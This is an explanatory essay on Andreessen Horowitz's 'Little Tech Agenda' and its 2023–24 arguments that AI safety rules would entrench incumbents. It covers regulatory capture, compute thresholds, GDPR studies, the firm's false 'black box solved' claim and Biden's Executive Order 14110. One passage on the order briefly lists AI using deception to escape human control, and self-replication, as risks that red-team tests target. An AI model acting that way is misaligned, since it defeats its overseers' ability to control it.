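# Andreessen Horowitz's "Little Tech Agenda" and its 2024 case against AI safety rules

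## The firm, the startups it speaks for and the terms of the dispute

*The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, is a political manifesto on behalf of technology startups. The two run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California, better known as a16z. They published the Agenda on July 5, 2024, and endorsed Donald Trump for president later that month. They had argued since 2023 that AI safety rules would protect large companies from new competitors. After Trump won, Andreessen added that Biden officials had told him in meetings in spring 2024 that AI would stay in the hands of two or three companies under government control. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) reports that the firm has since become a key adviser on AI to White House officials and Republican congressional staff.

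### How a16z earns its money

Andreessen and Horowitz founded companies before they became full-time investors. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first web browser to show images within a page, and co-founded Netscape. The two men later built Opsware, a software company that Hewlett-Packard acquired in 2007. They opened a16z in July 2009 with a $300 million fund. By the end of 2021 the firm managed $55 billion, which Fortune described as an accumulation of startup shares and crypto tokens. a16z put the figure at $42 billion in the spring of 2024, and Birnbaum and Seddiq put it at $90 billion early in 2026.

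A venture capital firm raises most of its money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young private companies. It charges its investors a yearly management fee and keeps a share of any profit. The profit comes only when the firm can sell its shares for cash, usually because the startup has listed on a stock exchange or a larger company has bought it.

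Suppose a firm buys a fifth of each of ten startups for $20 million apiece. Nine fail, and the tenth sells for $2 billion. The firm has spent $200 million and gets back $400 million, all from one company. (This ignores later funding rounds, which would shrink the firm's share somewhat.) Such an investor can tolerate many failures but cares a lot about anything that limits the value of the rare winner or blocks its sale. One of a16z's winners was GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. The firm invested $100 million in it in 2012 and received more than $1 billion when Microsoft bought it in 2018.

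AI rules can raise or lower these returns. A safety test or a reporting duty costs money, and a fixed cost is a larger burden for a company with ten employees than for one with a hundred thousand. Liability for what users do with a model would fall on the startups that train models. If it also led large developers to stop publishing their models, it would hurt the many startups that build products on them. But a duty that applied only to the largest developers would cost most startups nothing and might slow their strongest rivals. How much a16z could lose therefore depends on which companies a rule covers and which companies a16z has invested in.

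### The vocabulary of the dispute

Andreessen and Horowitz define Little Tech as technology startups, in contrast to Big Tech incumbents. Mistral, a French AI company that was seven months old when a16z announced its investment, easily fits the definition. The definition sets no limit on a company's size, age or funding, so it is unclear when a startup stops counting as Little Tech.

An incumbent is an established company with a strong position in its market, such as Google in web search. Incumbents have better-known brands, more customers and more money than startups. Andreessen and Horowitz say incumbents also have a political advantage, the "ability to wire the government against startup competitors."

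Andreessen and Horowitz fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them and the rules come to serve those companies. For example, a state's hospitals might help write a law that bars anyone from opening a new hospital without first proving that the area needs one. The law may prevent some waste, but it also shields existing hospitals from competition. Andreessen and Horowitz see signs of capture in the rising prices of education, health care and housing, although prices can rise for other reasons. Showing capture requires evidence that incumbents shaped a rule and separate evidence that the rule serves them, because a rule can burden small companies more heavily even if no large company asked for it, and a large company can lobby for a rule that ends up not helping it.

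A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023, but it had long since stopped being one by March 2026, when OpenAI (2026) presented GPT-5.4 as its most capable model. The term is awkward to write into law because the models it covers change with every release.

Lawmakers have therefore looked for something they can measure, and the usual choice is a compute threshold: an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

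6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

The main threshold in the Biden AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, was 10^26 operations, about sixteen times as much. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and a startup that trains only small models can tell that the rule doesn't apply to it. But computation is a rough measure of what a model can do. A fixed threshold covers more companies as chips get cheaper, and better training methods allow increasingly capable models to fall below it.

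Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model such as the French company Mistral's Mistral 7B. a16z and many others call such models "open source", though publishing the weights does not necessarily mean publishing the training data or code. In *Investing in Mistral*, a16z says the developers who gather around these models seldom train new ones from scratch, but test, adapt and compress existing ones. The firm expects this work to produce cheaper and safer software. Open models are difficult to regulate because the original developer cannot recall weights once they are public and has little control over what other people do with them. A rule that holds the original developer responsible for later modifications therefore places a heavier burden on developers who release open models than on those who offer access only through their own servers.

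### What the firm held in 2024

By the summer of 2024 a16z had invested in AI companies of very different sizes. It led Mistral's December 2023 funding round, which raised €385 million and valued the company at €2 billion, according to an announcement by a16z's lawyers, Latham & Watkins, *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023). The investment fits the firm's public argument well, because Mistral was young, independent and committed to publishing its models, and restrictions on open weights would have directly harmed its business.

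Character.AI, a consumer service whose users create chatbot characters and talk with them, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion in March 2023, in a round that a16z led (SiliconANGLE, *Character.AI personalized chatbot service raises $150M at $1B valuation*, 2023). In *Investing in Character.AI*, the a16z partner Wang (2023) announced that she would join the company's board. She wrote that it had trained its own language model from scratch and that users spent an average of two hours a day on the service. Rules on how companies build models and rules on what they offer to consumers could therefore both apply to Character.AI.

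xAI is harder to describe as little. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023, and in May 2024 it raised $6 billion from a group that included a16z, on top of an existing valuation of $18 billion, according to the Associated Press in *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024). The round put it in the richest tier of OpenAI's potential rivals. The Irish Times, in *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024), ranked it by capital raised alongside Anthropic, which had taken in more than $8 billion. A company with that much money can train models on a scale that compute thresholds aim at.

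The firm had also bought into OpenAI, though the evidence for the early stake is second-hand. ForkLog's *OpenAI Concludes Share Sale Valued at $86 Billion* relays a TechCrunch report that a16z was among the buyers when OpenAI sold $300 million of shares in April 2023, at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI itself named a16z as a co-leader of a $122 billion round that valued the company at $852 billion. If the 2023 report is right, a16z was warning about rules that would entrench the leading AI companies while it owned part of one. Such rules might have raised the value of its OpenAI shares and lowered that of its Mistral shares, while light regulation would have been good for both investments.

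The firm's dispute with the Biden administration was about crypto as well as AI. The firm first invested in Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2013, and by 2021 it held the largest stake of any investor, worth an estimated $9.7 billion. Its dedicated crypto funds grew from $300 million in 2018 to $4.5 billion in 2022. Andreessen and Horowitz complain about the treatment of both blockchain and AI companies. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, counted nearly $50 million in political contributions from the firm since December 2023, most of it to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main political committee.

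Andreessen also has a personal tie to Meta, one of the largest incumbents. He joined its board in June 2008, when it was still called Facebook and a year before he co-founded a16z, and Meta's *Leadership and Governance* still listed him as a director in July 2026. A director owes a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders, so Andreessen has spoken for startups while obliged to protect the interests of a company they compete with. On AI, Meta's interests partly coincide with those of startups. Meta released the Llama family of open-weight models, Mistral's founders had helped to build Llama, and rules against open weights would have hurt both companies. OpenAI sold access to its leading models but did not release their weights. On this issue, open developers were on one side and closed developers on the other, and each side included large and small companies.

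### Where Little Tech ends

Karpf, who teaches digital politics at George Washington University, thinks the label is a cover for the firm's portfolio. He argues that a16z opposes Big Tech only where Big Tech competes with companies a16z owns, and is glad to see the giants buy those companies because a purchase turns its shares into cash. His article is a polemic and treats the firm's motives as obvious. But the Agenda supports his point about acquisitions, because in it Andreessen and Horowitz object to regulators who stop big companies from buying startups. They have a reason beyond their own returns, since investors will put less money into startups if they see fewer ways to get it out. Even so, each purchase makes an incumbent larger and removes a possible challenger, and the manifesto presents challengers as the remedy for stagnation.

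The firm's holdings in xAI and OpenAI and its board seat at Meta raise a related difficulty, which Karpf does not discuss. If a company worth $24 billion after its latest funding round still counts as Little Tech, the term describes a company's youth and ambitions more than its need for protection. *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department was examining, under a 1914 law, whether a16z partners sit on the boards of competing AI companies. The inquiry does not establish wrongdoing, and it concerns competition among AI companies more than the divide between startups and giants.

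a16z's nearest approach to an answer is a statement of purpose. Andreessen and Horowitz write that the firm's political work is entirely about defending Little Tech, and that it backs or opposes politicians on that ground alone, whatever their party. They also observe that today's dominant companies began as startups and turned to government for protection only after they had won. On that view a well-funded challenger such as xAI is still a challenger, and what matters is whether a company uses the law to keep others out. The reply has some force against the complaint about size. It does not deal with Andreessen's duties to Meta.

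Writing as a16z's heads of AI policy and government affairs, Perault and McCune (2025) argue in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. This proposal does not depend on the "Little Tech" label, because it would spare Meta, Google and OpenAI the cost of complying with development rules, as well as startups. AI companies would still face rules about use. Karpf quotes one such rule from a Federal Trade Commission warning of June 2024, that companies must not mislead people about therapy bots and AI companions, which obviously bears on a business like Character.AI's.

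These interests don't show that a16z was wrong. An investor with hundreds of startups is well placed to know what a legal duty costs a small company, but also has a motive to exaggerate it. The dispute comes down to two questions of fact. The first is whether the AI rules of 2023 and 2024 favored incumbents. Reading the rules can settle much of this, because they show which companies were covered, what those companies had to do and who was exempt. The second is whether Biden officials planned to confine AI to a few firms. The evidence on this is weaker. It consists mainly of the recollections of people who were in private meetings, which can be compared with what the administration did in public. The two questions could have different answers. Officials who wanted open competition could have written a rule that happened to burden startups. Officials could also have said in a meeting that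 they expected AI to end up with two or three companies, even if no rule existed to bring that about.

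## 2023: the argument that AI rules would create a cartel

The firm's case against AI rules dates from June 2023, thirteen months before the Agenda. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that exaggerated fear of AI would lead governments to shelter a few large companies from competition. ChatGPT was then six months old. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most powerful AI models, and hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

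### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen took his model from Bruce Yandle, an American economist who published it in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle concluded that industry and labor want regulators to give them "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses", in a passage reproduced in the economics blog Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025). A carefully designed rule can provide that protection while the public believes that the rule serves the public good. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle gives the example of London's weavers, who in the thirteenth century got relief from competition through a clause in Magna Carta that set a standard for all cloth woven in the realm.

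The name comes from bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, explains that bootleggers favored such bans because legal, taxed drink competed with their untaxed moonshine. Their financial interest might not have been enough to persuade a legislature. Baptists wanted the same ban for moral reasons, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Andreessen uses the national prohibition of the 1920s as his example instead, but the logic is the same. He applies it to AI as follows:

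1. Every important new technology sets off a moral panic, which inflates concerns that may be legitimate.
2. Sincere believers in an AI catastrophe, the Baptists, demand new laws to prevent it.
3. The chief executives of large AI companies, the bootleggers, support these laws because regulatory barriers would protect them from startups and open-source software.
4. The bootleggers are better at politics than the Baptists, so they get the laws they want. The outcome is a cartel of AI vendors with the government's blessing.

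Yandle's theory, which he later called "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, described a coalition. In the fourth step, Andreessen goes further and claims that one side of the coalition regularly cheats the other. He supports this with a single case, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He writes that reformers wanted to break up the banks that had been too big to fail in 2008, but the banks co-opted the law and are now much larger.

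The largest banks grew after Dodd-Frank passed in 2010, but this does not show that the law caused their growth. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had about $2.2 trillion in assets at the end of 2008 and about $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022. That is an increase of nearly 70%, but the US economy grew by about as much in current dollars. Dodd-Frank also puts its strictest requirements on the largest banks, though their lobbyists may well have weakened the law.

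The US clean air law of 1977 is a better example of what Yandle had in mind. Power plants could have cut their sulfur emissions by burning low-sulfur coal from the West. Congress in effect required new plants to install scrubbers whatever coal they burned. This suited the eastern producers of high-sulfur coal, who had lobbied on the same side as environmental groups. The pollution was real, and the coal producers influenced how Congress chose to reduce it. By analogy, good evidence of capture in AI would be a rule that suits large developers better than another rule that would reduce the risk just as much.

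In 2023 there was some evidence for Andreessen's third step. The Press Herald reported in early November that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had supported licensing by an independent government body, and that leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had called the risks serious. But Altman had also written that he wanted rules for established companies working on powerful models, and that governments should be careful not to damage competition. A company trying to shut out startups has little reason to ask for rules that spare them, although it risks nothing by asking before anyone has drafted a bill. Investors and open-source advocates were unconvinced. Garry Tan, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy", and the AI researcher Andrew Ng feared that Big Tech's lobbyists would shape the rules in its favor. In a February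 2024 interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, Horowitz called parts of the Biden AI order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

a16z had made the same charge long before it took up AI. In 2014 Utah's insurance regulator objected to Zenefits, a startup in the firm's portfolio that gave employers free personnel software and earned commissions on the insurance they bought through it. a16z's *How 'Regulatory Capture' Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (2014) carries a post in which Andreessen called the attempted ban a classic example of capture. He had a point, since a rule against free software mainly protected existing brokers, and Utah changed its law the next year. But in 2016 the chief executive of Zenefits resigned after journalists and regulators found that some of its staff had been selling insurance without the required licenses. Of the two rules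 that got in the startup's way, one protected its competitors and the other protected its customers.

### What a fixed cost does to a small company

*VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports Andreessen's view that only companies with "fleets of lawyers" could get over the barrier. For example, suppose a rule required every AI developer to document its models, hire an outside tester and file reports, at a cost of $2 million a year. A startup with a yearly budget of $10 million would spend 20% of it on compliance, while a company with a yearly budget of $100 billion would spend 0.002%.

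Real rules usually have a part that grows with the company as well. If compliance costs a fixed amount F plus a share v of the budget B, the burden as a share of the budget is

(F + vB) / B = F/B + v.

The second term is the same for every company, so only F/B favors large ones, because it shrinks as the budget grows. The fixed cost can make a rule profitable for an incumbent. If the incumbent sells $100 billion of products a year and the rule keeps out one rival that would have taken 0.1% of those sales, the incumbent keeps $100 million in revenue and pays $2 million to comply.

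An exemption for small developers changes the result. The table compares a rule that applies to everyone with one that exempts companies with budgets below $100 million.

| Company | Yearly budget | Burden if the rule covers everyone | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $10 million | 20% | 0 |
| Well-funded challenger | $200 million | 1% | 1% |
| Incumbent | $100 billion | 0.002% | 0.002% |

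With the exemption, the incumbent pays $2 million that the startup does not, so the rule now slightly favors the startup. The heaviest burden falls on companies just above the threshold, and a well-funded startup like Mistral could easily be one of them. The Biden AI order and SB 1047 both used size thresholds, so the last column describes them better than the one before it, though their effects depend largely on where each threshold was set.

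A law may still burden a startup that it exempts. Someone has to read the law to find out that it does not apply, and Perault and McCune point out that a company of a few engineers has no head of policy to do this. The startup could also lose the open-weight models it builds on. These burdens are harder to estimate than a filing fee, and an exemption based on the startup's own size does not remove them.

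### Evidence from European privacy law

Economists have measured how one large technology law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected small companies. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and governs how organizations handle personal data. It applies to companies of almost any size, with minor concessions for small ones. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, so it could exceed a small company's annual revenue.

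In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. They subtracted the change in the United States after GDPR took effect from the change in the EU over the same period, assuming the two markets would otherwise have moved in parallel. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

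Those effects are large, but they cover only about four months under the law. They also measure Europe against the United States. If investors moved money from European startups to American ones, the same money counted as both a European loss and an American gain, and the comparison overstated how much Europe lost.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Concentration is usually measured as the sum of the squared market shares. For four equal vendors it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and if their shares shift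 to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it rises by 20% to 0.30, so the increase the paper found was moderate. Much of that increase came from the growing relative share of vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

The overall change in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising vendors. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied a longer period and found more lasting harm in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

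These studies support Andreessen's mechanism. A law meant to restrain large technology companies appears to have helped some of them, at least for a while, and the mechanism does not depend on Google having wanted this. But the findings apply best to AI rules that cover companies of every size, because small advertising vendors in 2018 could not avoid the GDPR. The GDPR may also have increased concentration in a way that other laws would not. Websites could be liable for what their vendors did with visitors' data, so they had reason to keep the well-known vendors, even if a small one could easily pay its own compliance costs. AI rules could have a similar effect if business customers feared liability for the models they buy. None of the three studies set out to measure the value of the privacy that people gained, so they cannot show whether the law did more good than harm.

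### Motives and risks

An executive can profit from a rule against a real danger, as fire alarm makers do from laws that require fire alarms. Andreessen concedes that identifying the actors and impugning their motives "isn't sufficient" and that he should answer the arguments on their merits. He goes through five feared harms and rejects four: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or produce crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, and would deal with it by enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defense. He considers the greatest danger to be that China will lead in AI.

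Andreessen makes two arguments against the fear that AI could cause human extinction. The first, that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive, is poor, since a chess program isn't alive either and still plays to win. The second, that nobody had said what observation would prove the fear wrong or how we would know that danger was near, was a fair challenge in 2023. But he soon returns to motives, describing concern about AI risk as a cult and counting people whom universities or think tanks pay to work on the subject as probable bootleggers. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor, pointed out in notes on a copy of the essay that Andreessen is a bootlegger by the same standard, because he earns more the more AI succeeds.

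Andreessen's conclusion depends on the risks being small. The plan at the end of his essay opposes a cartel protected by "incorrect claims of AI risk", which leaves open what to do if the claims are correct. Suppose a rule weakens competition, costing the public $5 billion a year, but would prevent an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, the rule prevents an expected loss of $10 billion a year and is worth having, even though incumbents profit from it. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion a year and the rule costs more than it saves. The bootleggers gain the same amount in both cases. Their gains are a good reason to look for a rule that does less harm to competition, but they are almost no evidence of how likely an accident is.

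Motives do matter for how far to trust someone's testimony. It is reasonable to discount an AI executive's warning if the executive's company would gain from a licensing law. The same discount applies to an investor who warns against regulation, but not to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (Dudley, 2018) draws on experience in several administrations and applies Yandle's theory to deregulation as well. In a campaign against AI rules, sincere believers in open software or free markets would be the Baptists, and a venture capital firm with AI investments would be a bootlegger. The argument had hardly changed by August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports a quarrel in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained that Silicon Valley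 libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down.

### The "black box" statements

The firm also falsely told three public bodies that the AI industry had solved the "black box" problem. Advocates of safety rules often call AI models "black boxes" because nobody can fully explain how they reach their answers. In early November 2023, days after Biden signed the AI order, a16z sent him an open letter that said "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The signatories included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, which a16z was about to fund, and Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify. The firm repeated the claim in written evidence to the UK Parliament. On December 6 Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, made it again at a Senate forum on AI risk. He wrote in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that the industry had "now solved this problem, ensuring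 the integrity of open source code models".

The firm's argument relied on this claim. Casado argued that open models do not need heavy regulation because thousands of people can inspect them and find their flaws. This works fairly well for ordinary software, because programmers can read its source code. But an AI model's weights are billions of numbers, and publishing them does not tell anyone what they mean. The comparison with open-source software holds only if researchers can interpret those numbers.

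Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to do that, rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, called it "massively against the scientific consensus", as Lovely reports in *Lies and deception*. Nanda added that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both accounts come from opponents of a16z, but Casado later acknowledged that the statement was wrong. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter, said that he hadn't proofread it and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect", though he did not care much about the issue. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

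A demonstration from late 2024, also described in *If Anyone Builds It*, shows some of what researchers could do a year after the letter. A small Llama model from Meta answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each part of the model, and had trained a second AI to summarize the results in English. They found that the question activated parts associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and in dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the parts for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. The work was impressive, but explaining one arithmetic mistake took a great deal of effort. In September 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long paper by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues from many laboratories, including Nanda, still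 described many unsolved questions.

The Transluce team could do this because Meta had published the model's weights. Casado could therefore have made the more modest claim that open models let outsiders study problems a closed developer might miss or keep to itself. This is a good argument for keeping open models legal, but it does not establish the firm's claim to two governments that they are safe.

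The mistake does not affect the separate worry about regulatory capture, which some legislators shared. In February 2024, the House of Lords committee that received a16z's evidence warned of a "real and growing" risk of such capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee also thought the British government had come to focus too much on a narrow view of AI safety.

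### Money for candidates

On December 14, 2023, eight days after Casado's Senate statement, Horowitz announced in a post called *Politics and the Future* that the firm would start giving money to political candidates. It would support those who favored an optimistic future built on technology and oppose those who wanted to choke off important technologies, including AI, crypto and biotechnology, regardless of their party or other views. His reason followed from the cartel argument. He said Big Tech was already well represented in Washington, but some of those companies cared more about capturing regulators and preserving their monopolies than about technological progress, so someone else had to speak for startups.

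## October 2023 to July 2024: what Biden's AI order required

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed the order that Horowitz called regulatory capture. Six weeks later, Horowitz announced that a16z would fund candidates. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, fills 36 pages and covers safety, immigration, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Most of it instructs federal agencies, but a few provisions placed duties on AI companies until Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

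### What companies had to report

In section 4.2, Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". He relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. To count as dual-use, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and work in a wide range of contexts. It also had to be good at, or easy to modify to become good at, tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and using deception to escape human control.

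A company with such a model had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company did in response.

These rules required companies to disclose information. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-team tests, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on matters such as biological weapons and self-replication, but section 4.2 did not require it to run any. Companies also did not need a license to train a model or approval to release one. Altman had proposed a licensing agency in May 2023, but Biden did not adopt the idea, so if OpenAI was a bootlegger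 in Andreessen's sense, it did not get the barrier it had asked for.

Anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Biden wanted US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, but that required a new regulation, which Commerce had proposed but not finalized by the summer of 2024.

Other parts of Biden's AI policy were voluntary. Companies could ignore NIST's guidelines on developing and testing models, and the safety commitments that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, had made at the White House in July 2023 were not binding. The government could test new models only with their developers' consent. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*, an opinion article from May 2026, says OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the new AI Safety Institute,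 part of NIST, early access to their models. The article calls Biden's approach "incredibly light touch", which is accurate for testing.

| Provision | Who had to act | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training, weights and test results | Developers of models above the threshold | Yes |
| Reports on very large computing clusters | Owners and buyers of clusters | Yes |
| Reports on foreign customers | US cloud companies | Only after a new regulation |
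| Guidelines for testing models | NIST | No |
| Early testing by the AI Safety Institute | Developers that agreed to it | No |
| Study of open-weight models | Commerce Department | No |
| Measures for competition and small business | Federal agencies | No |

Some critics thought Biden had asked for too little. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* quotes the researchers Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani on a "glaring absence of transparency requirements". The order required companies to inform the government, but not the public, about their most powerful models.

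### Which startups would have crossed the threshold

In an open letter to Biden in November 2023, a16z objected to the order's definition of a dual-use model, which the firm considered so broad and vague that it would burden small companies with reporting requirements. Le (2024) made the same case in a student law journal article, *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, arguing that only incumbents could meet the requirements.

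The definition is vague, since a developer cannot easily know whether someone could modify its model to do something dangerous. But who had to report depended on technical conditions that Biden told Commerce to set, not on the definition. Until Commerce set them, the duty applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for biological models. Le does not mention either threshold.

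The general threshold was expensive to reach. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10^12 × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 operations.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, could perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision most developers used. A well-run training job might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The run would therefore take

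10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $139 million, not including salaries, data and failed experiments. A company with 20,000 chips would need almost five months.

The threshold was high enough that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models in the world when it came out in July 2024, reached only 38% of it. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. By the same arithmetic, training took 26 million chip-hours and cost $53 million. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours, so the assumed speed is slightly optimistic.

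Few startups had the money to train a model with more computing power than Meta had used. A single training run at the threshold would have cost about a third of the €385 million that Mistral raised in December 2023, and more than nine-tenths of the $150 million that Character.AI raised earlier that year. It would have cost a little over 2% of the $6 billion that xAI raised in May 2024. Of the a16z investments described earlier, only xAI and OpenAI were likely to cross the threshold soon.

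Casado objected to the cost of reporting to the government, which he told the Press Herald would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. The effect would have been small. If the reports cost $2 million a year, they would add 1.4% to the price of one training run at the threshold, and a company that could afford the run could also afford the reports. The reporting requirement imposed no direct cost on ordinary startups.

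The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. It was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. By the same arithmetic, a training run of that size costs about $139,000, which many startups can afford. EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in June 2024. The argument that the order burdened small companies is much stronger for businesses like EvolutionaryScale than for chatbot developers, although a16z's main public complaints concerned general-purpose models and open source.

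The order was also unclear about startups that adapt other companies' models. It applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, but did not specify whether the original developer's operations counted toward an adapted version. If they did, a five-person startup that spent a week adjusting a very large open model might have had to report to the government. The ambiguity had no practical effect in 2024, because no open-weight model was known to exceed the threshold, but the Commerce Department would have needed to resolve it.

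The threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. Musk announced in July 2024 that xAI had begun training on a cluster of that size in Memphis. xAI, an a16z portfolio company, may therefore have been among the first required to report a cluster, but it could afford billions of dollars' worth of chips.

### The fear of a lower threshold

A startup below the order's threshold in 2024 might not have stayed exempt. Biden told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions and then "update as needed on a regular basis". The department could have lowered the threshold without a vote in Congress, and the order set no minimum.

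Falling chip prices would have had a similar effect. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $35 million after five years and less than $9 million after ten. Commerce could have raised the threshold but had no obligation to.

In a spring 2024 op-ed, a16z stated this fear more specifically. It argued that large companies could safely praise open models in public because they knew the rules would apply once an open model became a competitive threat. Llama 3.1 lends this some support, since it was close to the best closed models and a successor trained with three times as much computation would have crossed the threshold. But Llama 3.1 was developed by Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, and crossing the threshold would only have required Meta to file reports.

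Commerce did not lower the general threshold while the order was in force. When it proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it kept the threshold at 10^26. The rule was still a proposal when Trump took office.

Later evidence complicates the argument for both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable models in the world. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because the company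 had improved the later stages.

Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models. A commenter in the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest Claude models could still have used more. If so, Anthropic might still have had to report some of its work under Biden's order.

The disclosure weakens the claim that the order would have shut startups out of the market. A company could reach the frontier in 2026 with models below the order's reporting threshold, and a startup with equally good methods could have done the same without filing a report. The disclosure also weakens the case for the order, because Biden wanted early warning of dangerous models and a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed some of the most capable ones.

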